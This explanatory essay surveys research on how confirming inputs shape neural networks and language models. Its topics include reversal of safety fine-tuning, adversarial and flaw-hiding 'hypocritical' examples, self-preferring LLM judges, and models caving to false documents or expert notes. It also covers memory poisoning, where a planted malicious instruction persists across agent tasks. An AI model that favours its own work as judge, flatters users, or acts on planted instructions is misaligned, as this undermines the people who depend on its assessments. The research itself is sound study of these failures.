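Huang and colleagues trained models to answer safely and then unsafely, and in other runs to misbehave and then behave well. In both cases, the second round of training quickly reversed the effects of the first. This doesn't show which of the two explanations is right, because the second round always pushed the models back towards their starting behaviour.

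A better test would use data unrelated to safety. Huang and colleagues tried this with Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and safety still declined. But they had also used Alpaca to prepare every model before the safety training, so the decline could partly reflect a return to familiar material.

Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning can move aligned models back towards their pretrained versions in particular. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two aligned models on harmless instructions, choosing 3,000 of 15,000 examples by the size of their gradients. Examples with large gradients left the models closer to their pretrained versions than examples with moderate gradients did. In one Qwen model, the success rate of harmful requests rose from 2.1% to 18.4% after training on large-gradient examples, and to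 5.8% after training on moderate-gradient ones.

The researchers then checked whether the large gradients pointed from the aligned weights back to the pretrained ones. They found a modest tendency in the final layer, with effect sizes from 0.18 to 0.41, and none in the middle layers. They call this evidence preliminary. Many of the large-gradient examples also required short answers where the aligned model would have written long ones, so this difference in format may explain part of the shift. The return to pretrained behaviour is well documented, but none of these experiments distinguishes an active pull towards it from the ordinary effect of surprising labels on a model largely shaped by pretraining.

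### Whether more training makes a pattern harder to remove

Another possible explanation for the TinyLlama result is that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to any change in its weights. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, after the same kind of instruction training. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) did over 2% worse on several standard tests than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, which they attribute to this sensitivity. A more sensitive model could lose its alignment faster even if it has no particular tendency to return to its pretrained behavior. Greater sensitivity is also nearly the opposite of entrenchment, since it makes existing abilities easier to damage.

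Neural networks can also lose plasticity, meaning they become less able to learn from new data. This is easiest to produce in small networks, but *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) reports that enlarging an image classifier to the largest size that fit in one graphics processor's memory did not eliminate it.

In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026), Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge looked for the same decline in language models with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting token embeddings. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens per language, and repeated the cycle many times. After each cycle, they trained a copy on Vietnamese and measured how quickly its loss fell. Every model eventually learned Vietnamese more slowly. The decline began after the first cycle in the two smallest models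 and after the seventh in one with 83 million weights.

They fitted a formula to these starting points in which the onset of the decline grows with model size to the power 0.83, so a model twice as large starts to decline after about 1.8 times as many tokens. The formula predicts that a model with a billion weights will start to decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens, close to where Springer and colleagues saw problems, and that one with seven billion will do so after about 9 trillion. Both figures are extrapolations to models much larger than any they tested.

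Three small models lost plasticity even without abrupt changes of language, when they trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, which is closer to a long run of confirming data. The researchers measured weight growth, inactive units and changes in attention, but none of these consistently tracked the decline. Learning speed often changed by only a percent or two. Slower learning of Vietnamese is a general difficulty, and it need not make any particular belief or habit harder to correct.

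Ren and colleagues found that long training on PubMed, a collection of medical papers, made their models slower to learn mathematics, programming and general question-answering, but not further PubMed text. They trace part of the problem to the output layer, which turns the network's internal activity into scores and also carries the error signal back to earlier layers. Training on PubMed weakened the error signal that reached those layers when the models trained on other tasks. This could be self-reinforcing, because a weaker signal leaves more of the learning to the output layer, which may then specialise further. Restoring that layer to its original weights recovered some of the lost learning speed. The researchers didn't try to overturn anything the models had learned from PubMed.

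Huang and colleagues ran the experiments closest to that test. They varied the length of the first round of training before reversing it, and the models quickly returned to their starting behaviour however long that round had lasted. More confirming examples did not make the trained behaviour noticeably harder to remove. The variety of the examples mattered more, since among equally safe models, those trained on a fixed template of safe answers lost their safety faster than those trained on varied answers. Repeating nearly identical confirming text may therefore produce a less durable pattern than varying it.

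Huang and colleagues took models whose behaviour had returned to roughly its starting level and trained them again on the first kind of data. The longer the first round had lasted, the faster the models relearned the behaviour. This held for safe answers, misbehaviour, and both positive and negative film reviews. Longer training had not, however, protected the behaviour from reversal. The tests used models with at most eight billion weights and short fine-tuning runs, so it is unclear whether a pattern built up over the whole of pretraining would be reversed as easily.

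## Crafted inputs that match what a fixed network already responds to

A network with fixed weights can give very different answers to two nearly identical inputs. Someone who can measure how strongly each part of an input affects the network's scores can use those measurements to adjust the input and change the answer or make it more certain.

### One calculation, two directions

To craft an input, an attacker reverses the roles in training, holding the weights fixed and adjusting the example by the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Let x be an image, y its correct label, L the loss and δ a small change to the pixels. The attacker looks for the δ that

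- maximises L(x + δ, y), to make the network wrong, or
- minimises L(x + δ, y), to make it right or more certain,

with no pixel value changing by more than a limit ε, which is small enough to escape notice. The first search produces an adversarial example. The usual method for both is projected gradient descent, which takes a step up or down the loss, trims any pixel that has passed the limit, and repeats.

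Suppose the A/B model classifies images from CIFAR-10, each of which consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. A common choice of ε is 8/255, or about 0.031. If a change of one unit in any of the numbers would move the score gap by 0.05, then moving all 3,072 by 0.031 in the direction that favours A adds about 4.8 to the gap. The gap rises from 2.2 to 7.0, and the probability of A from 0.9 to 0.999. Moving every number the other way lowers the gap to −2.6 and the probability to about 0.07. Each number has a negligible effect alone, but thousands of them add up. (Real networks are not this simple, which is why the method takes several steps.)

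As in training, the gradient shrinks when the network is nearly certain, but an attacker can avoid this by using only the sign of the gradient for each pixel. The score gap can then keep growing at the same rate, although the probability has little room left to rise.

### Whether the sensitivities are useful

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many of these sensitivities come from predictive patterns in the data rather than from defects. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if its product with the label is positive on average, and robustly useful if that average stays positive after an adversary makes the worst permitted change to each image. They claim that image collections contain many features that are useful but not robust.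 People can't see these features, but a network trained only for accuracy learns them along with visible ones such as ears and tails.

To test this, they changed each training image slightly until a trained classifier assigned it a chosen new class. They then labelled each image with its new class, so a picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network from scratch on only these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with their true labels.

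When the researchers chose the new classes at random, the network scored 63.3% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10% and normal training 95.3%. In a harder version, each class had a fixed replacement, so every dog was relabelled as a cat. The network still scored 43.7%, although one that relied on visible shapes would have called real dogs cats and scored close to zero. On a simplified version of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the network scored 87.9% with random classes and 64.4% with fixed replacements, against 96.6% for normal training. The changes that had fooled the first network evidently contained something that helped the second one recognise real cats.

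An adversarial image of this kind works against the network's original answer, but it does so through faint features that the network already associates with the new class.

Several researchers questioned how much the result shows. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that a small change to an image can also add a trace of robust features. A simple classifier restricted to ten such features scored 23.5% after training on the images with random classes, so these traces may explain part of the 63.3%. The classifier scored only 6.81% after training on the images with fixed replacements, so the objection does not undermine that harder experiment.

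Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, searched for changes that would fool one network while ten others trained on the same data still gave the right answer. These changes fooled their target 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, whereas changes made by the standard method fooled the new network 52.1% of the time. A network trained on mislabelled images made with Nakkiran's method scored 2.5% on the true labels and 75.9% on the shifted ones, because it had learned to label dogs as cats. Some sensitivities are therefore specific to one set of weights and don't reflect the data. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all sensitivities did, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) now treats such cases separately as "adversarial bugs".

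Wrongly labelled images may be able to teach a new network without any altered pixels. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, labelled the training images with its answers, and kept only the 18,768 it had got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered, wrongly labelled images reached 49.7% on the ordinary test. Wallace concluded that the wrong labels pass on information about the first network. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, but argue that useful features are what the new network receives. They also argue that Nakkiran's images passed on nothing useful, though those too matched the first network's answers.

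Non-robust features may also be useful only for training with labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on non-robust and robust features by four methods, three of which use no labels. They divided each resulting accuracy by the same method's accuracy on ordinary images. For CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.307 with non-robust features and 0.791 with robust ones. The researchers regard the non-robust features as shortcuts for learning from labels.

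Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, instead attribute adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap slightly. The overlap does little harm on normal inputs, where few features are active, but an attacker can activate many features a little so that their small contributions to one target feature add up. In a toy network that represented 100 features with 20 units, more superposition made the network easier to attack, and training it to resist attacks reduced the superposition. For real image networks the evidence is indirect, because nobody can yet measure or control their superposition directly. On this account, an adversarial change contains pieces of useful features, which would also explain why a second network can learn from it.

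Whichever explanation is right, the attacker exploits sensitivities the network already had. Ordinary training may even favour fragile features. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) proves, for a simplified kind of data, that gradient descent mainly learns common but fragile features instead of rarer but robust ones. Similarly, in gradient starvation, a common feature crowds out a rare one.

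### Objects designed for easy recognition

In *Unadversarial Examples*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) used the loss-minimising search to design physical objects. They restricted the search to a sticker or an object's surface pattern, because a designer who controlled every pixel could write the answer into the image.

To make a sticker for tigers, their program repeatedly picks a photograph of a tiger, pastes the sticker on it at a random position, size and angle, and computes how each pixel of the sticker affects the loss. It then changes the sticker to lower the loss. For a surface pattern, the program draws a three-dimensional model of the object in random poses against random backgrounds and adjusts the pattern the same way.

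A sticker one-twentieth the size of the image raised accuracy on ImageNet by 26.3%. A sticker of that size also raised accuracy by an average of 31.7 percentage points on images degraded in 15 ways that the researchers had not used in designing the stickers. They then printed stickers on an ordinary inkjet printer and photographed household objects with and without them, using a phone. The stickers raised the share of poses classified correctly from 22% to 83% for a toy racing car, from 67% to 83% for a model plane, from 39% to 56% for a coffee pot and from 22% to 44% for an eggnog carton. In a simulator, a drone landed faster and more reliably when the landing pad had an optimised pattern.

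These effects are large for a method that doesn't change the network, but they partly measure recognition of the sticker. The designer knows the right answer and adds evidence for it. A racing-car sticker on a teapot would probably push the classifier towards "racing car" too, which is how adversarial stickers work. The sticker matched what the network had already learned about racing cars, but it didn't always strengthen the network's existing answer, since the classifier got the toy car wrong in most poses without it.

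### Flawed networks that pass their tests

The same search can hide a network's mistakes. *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2020) defines a hypocritical example as an image that a network would get wrong, but that someone has altered slightly so that the network gets it right. Such images are dangerous when a company tests a network before using it. If the test images come from the internet, checking their labels by hand will not reveal small changes to their pixels. Tao and colleagues also imagine an attacker disguised as a road cleaner who alters the stop signs along the official test route for self-driving cars, so that the network passes the test but later fails on ordinary signs.

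They measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ε at 8/255, for networks in various states of disrepair:

| Network | Ordinary images | Loss maximised | Loss minimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, normal training | 95.41% | 0.00% | 100.00% |
| WideResNet, trained on random labels | 10.21% | 0.00% | 100.00% |
| WideResNet, untrained | 10.06% | 0.34% | 40.64% |
| VGG-16, untrained | 9.76% | 0.45% | 57.25% |
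| Simple fully connected network, untrained | 8.56% | 0.00% | 99.56% |

A network that had learned nothing useful from random labels therefore got a perfect score on the altered images. The last row shows that tiny changes to the images could make even an untrained network, with random weights, give nearly every right answer. Being able to steer a network to an answer is therefore not evidence that training taught it anything about that answer. A hypocritical example is also a contrary input, even though its new answer is correct, because it replaces the network's own answer.

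Tao and colleagues propose measuring the danger by hypocritical risk, the share of images for which some permitted change makes the network give the correct answer. Training on adversarial examples lowered this risk, but it remained substantial. On networks trained that way, hypocritical changes succeeded much more often than attempts to force a particular wrong answer. This may be because a network that makes a mistake often ranks the correct label second, so a small change is enough to move it to first.

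### Judges that favour predictable text

Words can't be changed by small amounts as pixels can, so the pixel method does not carry over directly to text. But a writer can choose among many wordings of the same content, and some language models respond to how predictable the wording is. The standard measure of predictability is perplexity, which is e raised to the model's average loss per token. If the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, and if it gives every token 0.1, the perplexity is 10. A model usually assigns low perplexity to its own writing.

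Companies and researchers often use one language model to grade the output of another. Such a judge may show self-preference, which means rating its own output higher than the output deserves. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) tested eight models on conversations in which people had already picked the better of two replies. When people preferred GPT-4's reply to another model's, GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time. When they preferred the other model's reply, GPT-4 agreed only 42.5% of the time. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight models. Three of the models slightly undervalued their own replies.

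That difference overstates the bias if GPT-4 usually wrote the better reply. People preferred its reply in about 88% of these comparisons, and any imperfect judge that leaned towards the usual winner would misjudge a larger share of the comparisons GPT-4 lost. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) avoids this problem by using mathematics, factual questions and programming, where the right answer is known. It found that much of the self-preference of capable models was justified. Harmful self-preference occurred mostly on questions that the judge itself had answered wrongly. Stronger models made fewer such mistakes, but showed more harmful self-preference when they did.

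When a judge model gets a question wrong, its own output is a confirming input, because it gives the wrong answer that the judge already favours. But the judge might approve the same mistake from another model. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore replaces the judge's answer with another model's answer that has the same outcome, and counts only the difference between the judge's verdicts on the two as self-preference. The paper reports that some of the apparent bias in earlier tests came from the judge's uncertainty.

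In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had twelve models judge one another's work against checklists. On programming problems, the judge had to say whether the code would pass each of a set of tests, and the researchers could check the answers by running the code. For the failed tests, they divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own code by the rate at which it wrongly passed unrelated models' code. Most judges had ratios above 1. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a ratio of about 20, although 97% of its verdicts were correct overall.

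Models that program better make subtler mistakes, which could inflate that figure. When Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with one strong rival at a time, using only tests that both had failed, the ratio was still between about 5 and 12. The effect was much smaller on a benchmark of medical conversations, where GPT-5's ratio was 1.54. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had a ratio of 0.71 there, meaning it was harsher on itself than on others. Even so, self-preference shifted some models' scores on that benchmark by up to 10 points, enough to change a ranking.

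### Whether predictability is the cause

Wataoka and colleagues suspected that judges favour any text with low perplexity, rather than their own text as such. They grouped pairs of replies by the difference in perplexity and found that most of the judges they could test preferred the more predictable reply more often than people did. When the difference in perplexity was the same, it mattered little whether the judge had written the reply. They could not test GPT-4 this way because its perplexities were unavailable.

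Later results suggest that perplexity is at most a partial cause. Pombal and colleagues repeated their comparison using only the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity for each judge. If perplexity were the whole cause, the ratio should have fallen to about 1. It was 0.94 for following simple instructions and 1.03 for medical conversations, but 1.48 for programming. Whether the judge recognised the output as its own mattered more. On programming, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs that judges correctly identified as theirs and 0.72 for those they did not. This correlation may not be causal, since code that a judge recognises may also contain the mistakes it is most likely to repeat.

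*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compares answers in different languages and finds a correlation of only −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference and the difference in (log) perplexity, which accounts for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. With perplexity held equal, the judge was still more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one.

The causal evidence is stronger for retrieval systems, which rank documents by their relevance to a search. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) finds that retrievers built from pretrained language models overrate documents with low perplexity. To separate cause from correlation, the paper uses an instrumental variable, a factor that should affect the relevance score only by changing perplexity. Using only the estimated variation in perplexity that comes from this factor, it finds that lower perplexity raises the score. The paper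 proposes that the gradients for predicting text and for judging relevance are correlated, so a network trained for one task carries some of its preferences into the other. A correction applied at run time, without retraining, reduced the bias.

It is unclear whether a judge can avoid self-preference by reasoning. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* found that writing out a long chain of reasoning before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference. Pombal and colleagues found no such benefit on simple instructions, where Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio was 0.98 by default and around 1.6 at every reasoning setting they tried. A majority vote among judges from five model families reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

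Access to evidence may not remove self-preference either. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave judges tools to check whether an AI agent had finished its task, along with a false note about the result. On two sets of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had carried out, the note overturned fewer of Sonnet's correct verdicts than of Claude Opus 4.7's. This fits self-preference, but the two judges may simply differ in how easily a false note changes their verdicts, regardless of whose work they are judging.

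An outsider could therefore gain something by writing in a style that a judge or retriever tends to score highly, though this is far less reliable than a crafted change to an image. Neither kind of input changes the weights. If someone peels the sticker off the toy car, the classifier goes back to recognising it in 22% of poses, however many stickered cars it has processed. Such an input cannot entrench a pattern either, because later training would start from the same weights. The effect can outlast the input if someone trains a network on the crafted inputs, as researchers have done by adding loss-minimising noise to training images, or uses a biased judge's scores as rewards.

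## Confirming text in a language model's context and memory

Text in a language model's context can strengthen an answer for as long as the text stays there. The simplest supporting text is a copy of the answer.

### Repetition

Language models sometimes repeat a sentence indefinitely. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, gave a model the start of an article about a lunar crater. The model wrote that the crater was at the edge of the northern highlands, then wrote the same sentence over and over. Only about 0.02% of sentences in the Wikipedia articles it had learned from repeat the one before, so the model wasn't simply imitating them.

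Xu and colleagues repeated a sentence up to 100 times in a language model's context and recorded the probability the model gave each word in every copy. They did this with 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random words. More than 90% of the words were more probable in the second copy than in the first. The probabilities kept rising with further copies and eventually levelled off. They rose faster for the ordinary sentences, which were more probable to begin with, than for the random strings.

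Some of this apparent special advantage for patterns the model already holds would occur even if every copy had the same effect. If each copy added 1 to the score gap, an answer that started at a probability of 0.5 would pass 0.9 after three copies, and one that started at 0.01 would need seven.

In larger models, the effect of repetition depends much less on how probable the text was at first. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) repeated the sentence "Answer is A" to Meta's LLaMA-7B and raised the probability of A from 0.03 to almost 1. In models with up to 65 billion weights, ten copies raised the probability of even random strings of words from near zero to near one. Repetition can therefore strengthen what a model already favours, but it works about as well on text the model would almost never have written.

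The copies need not be exact. Yan and colleagues kept two words of a sentence fixed and replaced the others with new random words in each copy. After several copies, the first word raised the probability of the second from about 0 to 0.4 if they were adjacent, and to about 0.2 if they were further apart. This effect helps a model follow the format of worked examples, but can also mislead it. After a series of examples that all had the answer "True", LLaMA-65B judged a sentence about falling newspaper revenue to be positive.

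Models probably learn this from ordinary text. Yan and colleagues counted words in English Wikipedia and found that the more often a word had already appeared in a stretch of 1,024 tokens, the likelier it was to appear again. Training a model to predict such text therefore rewards copying. Training can also weaken the tendency to copy. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned their model on artificially repeated sentences, with a loss that penalised it for making each copy as probable as the last. The model then repeated itself much less and predicted normal text as well as before.

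### How a model copies

The usual explanation involves attention heads, components that bring information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. Suppose the text so far is A B C A B. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, one kind of head has already stored, at the position of C, the information that B came just before it. At the second B, another kind, called an induction head, uses that information to find C and makes it more probable as the next word. When researchers disabled the induction heads in a small model, it became worse at learning from its prompt.

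A second set of heads appears to copy meaning. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) finds that these concept induction heads work alongside heads that copy word for word, and that they matter for tasks such as translation. They might let a paraphrase reinforce an answer even when the two share no words.

But copying has limits. In *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), an ordinary model with 1.7 billion weights predicted the second copy of a random sequence of 2,048 tokens worse than uniform guessing. Induction heads may not explain every loop. According to *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025), many heads each contribute a little to spontaneous repetition, while repetition set up by a prompt relies on a partly different set.

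The effect also occurs in speech models that listen and talk at the same time. In *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations*, Kim, Godiva and colleagues (2026) inserted the word "purple", which had not come up before, into the output of two such models, Moshi and PersonaPlex. The more often they inserted it, the more often the models said it in the next 20 seconds. When the models got stuck repeating a word in long conversations, it was usually a common one such as "then", "you" or "yeah". In PersonaPlex, the repeated word was already becoming more frequent before the loop began.

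Without intervention, 65% of Moshi's runs and 90% of PersonaPlex's fell into repetition. Kim and colleagues added a penalty on recently used words and a fix for a separate fault that caused silence and gibberish. Repetition then dropped to 0% of runs for Moshi and 2.5% for PersonaPlex, with no retraining.

### Evidence for and against what a model learned

Unlike bare repetition, a document can give a model reasons. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, tested how eight language models respond to documents that agree or disagree with what they learned in training. They asked each model a question without any documents and had it write a passage supporting its answer. They then had ChatGPT write a coherent passage supporting a different answer. To make sure the model held its original answer firmly, they discarded the question if the model changed its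 answer after reading its own supporting passage.

The models then answered again with various mixtures of passages in the prompt. Xie and colleagues counted how often each model kept its original answer, as a share of the cases in which it chose either that answer or the alternative. For questions about people, places and creative works, three of the models gave these results:

| Passages for and against the original answer | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | Llama 2 70B |
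|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for, 2 against | 8.9% | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| 1 for, 2 against | 50.3% | 30.0% | 21.6% |
| 1 for, 1 against | 65.4% | 43.0% | 58.4% |
| 2 for, 2 against | 75.4% | 63.3% | 62.9% |
| 2 for, 1 against | 91.0% | 86.2% | 72.9% |
| 2 for, 0 against | 99.8% | 99.8% | 96.0% |

When all the evidence contradicted their original answer, the models nearly always changed it. Earlier researchers had found that models kept their original answers more often, but they had made contrary passages by swapping a single name, which left incoherent text such as a claim that London is the US capital and has the Washington Monument. Xie and colleagues reproduced the earlier result with swapped names, but the effect largely disappeared with coherent passages.

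They call the models' response to mixed evidence strong confirmation bias. But keeping the original answer more than half the time does not by itself show bias, because equally convincing passages on opposite sides should cancel out and leave a fair reasoner believing what it did before.

A better test is whether the rows of the table are consistent with supporting and contrary passages having equal weight. Suppose GPT-4 starts at 65.4%, and each supporting passage multiplies the odds of its original answer by 4.4, while each contrary passage divides them by 4.4. That factor is chosen to give the observed 8.9% after two contrary passages. GPT-4 should then keep its answer about 30% of the time with one passage for and two against, and 65% with two on each side. The actual figures were 50.3% and 75.4%. The same calculation for ChatGPT gives 15% and 43%, compared with actual figures of 30.0%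 and 63.3%. Both models therefore gave supporting passages some extra weight. This is only a rough check, because the percentages combine many questions and some of the extra passages came from human writers.

The wording of the passages may explain part of the effect. Most of the models compared a passage they had written with one written by ChatGPT, and language models sometimes favour text that is easy for them to predict. ChatGPT had written both of the passages it compared. When given one passage supporting its original answer and one contradicting it, ChatGPT kept that answer less often than any of the other seven models.

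The order of the passages sometimes mattered more than which side they supported. Llama 2 7B kept its original answer 33.3% of the time when the passage supporting it came first and 82.8% when that passage came second. GPT-4 kept its answer between 60% and 63% of the time in either order.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CONFLICTBANK*, repeated the comparison on twelve open models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights. All of them mostly switched to the contrary answer when given only evidence for it, but mostly kept their original answer when the context also included a passage supporting it. Within each model family, however, the larger models switched more often.

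### Contrary documents and newer models

Newer models still readily accept a document that contradicts their memory. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put one false sentence before each of 450 factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the conversation also contained the model's own earlier answer, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%.

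This agrees with Kumaran and colleagues' finding that models are less likely to change their first answer when it is visible to them. But the second version of the prompt also announced that a new source disagreed, and this warning may have made the models more careful. The supporting text was also just the model's own answer, with no new evidence.

How well known a fact was also mattered after the model had given its own answer. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick then accepted the false sentence for 84.6% of obscure facts and 53.8% of well-known ones. The instructions had a larger effect. Nearly all the models followed the document when Jeripity Venkata told them to rely only on it, but they followed it between 6% and 71% of the time when he told them to use their own knowledge. Some of the apparent gullibility may therefore reflect a reasonable assumption that the user wants an answer based on the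 document.

In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on harder questions about health, psychology and economics. They kept only questions that all five models answered correctly at least 80% of the time, so the models clearly held the right answers. When the researchers added a plausible document supporting a wrong answer, the models adopted that answer in most cases, though GPT-5.4 and Claude did so least often.

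Across these and two other sets of questions, only about a third of the responses mentioned that the document conflicted with what the model had learned in training. Models that mentioned the conflict were much more likely to keep the right answer. Google's Gemini and the two open models often mentioned it in their private reasoning but not in their answers to the user.

### Tests of belief revision and search

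Sadhu and colleagues built puzzles around invented objects, so any belief the models held about them came from earlier in the conversation, not from training. GPT-5.1 was right about 97% of the time when a fact supported a conclusion it had just accepted, and 3.5% of the time when a fact defeated one.

This is one of the largest apparent biases measured in a language model, but it could have a simpler explanation. A model that always repeated its last answer would get every supporting case right and every defeating case wrong. GPT-5-mini's results fit that explanation. It recognised 95.4% of the defeating facts as weakening the conclusion, yet revised its answer in only 20.3% of those cases.

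The effect also depends on the task, whether the model uses reasoning, and the order of the questions. In puzzles about categories and the properties they pass on, the difference between supporting and defeating facts shrank from 94 to 25 percentage points for GPT-5.1, and to almost nothing for GPT-5-mini. Turning on reasoning in Alibaba's Qwen3-32B cut the difference on the first task from 67 points to about 1. Without reasoning, the model's difference rose to 82 points when Sadhu and colleagues asked about the effect of a fact before asking about the conclusion.

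The one-sided searching that Jhaveri and colleagues saw in number puzzles also depends on the prompt and the reasoning mode. Telling Qwen3-32B to reverse one property of its last test raised its success rate in reasoning mode from 41% to 61%. The ratio of tests that contradicted its hypothesis to tests that fit it rose from 0.14 to 0.54.

Another prompt, which asked for two complementary rules, worked almost as well in reasoning mode, but without reasoning it lowered the same model's success from 33% to 10%. Jhaveri and colleagues also trained models to search in this less one-sided way without a special prompt, and the improvement carried over to a different discovery puzzle and to correcting mistakes in mathematics. These experiments mostly used models from 2024 and 2025, so the exact rates may not apply to newer ones.

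### Agreeing with someone else

Suppose a model choosing between answers A and B already favours A, and the user suggests A. The model may answer A because it already favoured A, or because of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. Both explanations predict the same answer, so an experimenter has to suggest B to tell them apart.

Brown and colleagues tested judges that can check an AI agent's work. They took the majority of three verdicts from each judge, then ran the judge again with a false note that a domain expert had reached the opposite conclusion. The note overturned up to 40% of the judges' correct verdicts.

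Between 67% and 75% of the two Claude judges' harmful reversals came after the judge had investigated and reached the right conclusion in its own words, only to side with the note. Their reversal rate was somewhat higher in longer investigations. Notes with a stated conclusion had much more influence than notes with a request to check something. Notes also had more influence when they used "definitely" rather than "might", and when they came from an expert rather than an earlier AI judge.

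Brown and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but the judges confirmed the expert's belief and gave up their own conclusions, which is the opposite of holding on to a prior belief. An outsider who can write such a note doesn't need to find out what the model already favours.

Whether a claim reassures or warns can matter as much as where it comes from. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked models to find security flaws in code and gave them notes from an automated code-analysis program. Some notes were false assurances that a missing safety check was present, and others were false warnings that an existing check was missing. The assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, while the warnings never significantly reduced accuracy. After a warning, the models looked for the check and often found it, but they tended to accept an assurance without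 looking.

Telling models to be sceptical did not reliably help. Having one model verify each note in a separate step, and then showing it which notes were false, recovered 12 points of accuracy. The gain in a second model was smaller and not statistically significant.

### Memory between sessions

Context effects matter more when they outlast the conversation. This can happen with AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools, because many of them have a memory. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a programming assistant that, without a memory, would retry on Monday the fix that crashed the program on Friday. A typical memory system writes notes after each session, retrieves the relevant ones before the next, and adds them to the prompt. A stored note can then influence the model in every session for which it is retrieved, although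 the weights never change.

Memory made models more sycophantic in several tests. *PersistBench* (2026) stored users' beliefs and then asked questions on which agreeing with those beliefs would be a mistake. The average failure rate ranged from about 89% on health to 99% on finance. Turning the memory off reduced failures substantially but did not eliminate them. The stored beliefs came from the user, so they did not necessarily confirm anything the model held, but they did amplify its existing tendency to agree.

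*Recalling Too Well* (2026) found that three memory systems made models agree with users' mistakes more often than leaving the earlier chat in the context did. Much of the increase came from the step that extracts facts from the conversation, possibly because a short note keeps the user's opinion and drops the doubts around it. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) separates the influence of retrieved notes on this agreement from that of the current prompt.

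Notes about the agent's own work come closest to reinforcing what it already does, but saving every answer does not automatically make the usual one more common. Suppose an agent starts with nine notes for A and one for B, answers each question by copying a note at random, and saves the answer as a new note. The expected share of A stays at 90%, but early answers have a lasting influence, so the share comes to differ between copies of the agent. In the long run, it settles above 95% in about 37% of copies and below 80% in about 13%. If a model follows the majority of its notes more closely than this, more copies will end up with nearly all A or nearly all B.

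An agent can introduce a systematic bias when it decides which notes to trust. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) examines agents that grade their own past work because they have no correct answers to check it against. They give some wrong answers high marks, then reuse them as examples. An answer that the model already favours could be reused more often because the model both produces it frequently and grades it generously.

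*Lessons from Luck* (2026) lists several recent reports of related problems, including agents whose written reflections repeat themselves and reinforce false beliefs. Other experiments introduce errors from outside rather than studying the agent's own habits. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) added noise to the starting memory of an agent called AgentDriver, which had performed well with correct notes. The agent's performance dropped rapidly within 500 runs, even though it saved nothing new. This shows how closely agents follow stored examples.

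The same is true of most security research on memory. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) placed a single malicious instruction in material that an agent read during one task, then followed the agent's behaviour through later tasks. Across 155 task sequences, all five memory systems they tested were vulnerable, though to very different degrees. The instruction was for something the agent would not otherwise have done, so a successful attack showed that memory could preserve a new behaviour.

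Yang and colleagues distinguish persistence, in which the agent keeps retrieving the original note, from propagation, in which its content carries over into later notes. To prevent automatic recopying, they left retrieved notes out of the record the agent saved after each session. The content could still spread if the agent acted on it and then recorded what it had done.

In *DriftGuard*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) use "memory drift" for cases where a misleading note changes what an agent does. To find the note responsible, they return the agent to the point just before an action, neutralise one note, and let the agent continue. If the action changes, that note probably caused the original action. A note's content is a poor guide to its effect, since a routine-looking note can do harm and a suspicious one can have no effect. The same method could test for reinforcement by comparing how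 often an agent makes a choice with and without a note that it made the same choice before.

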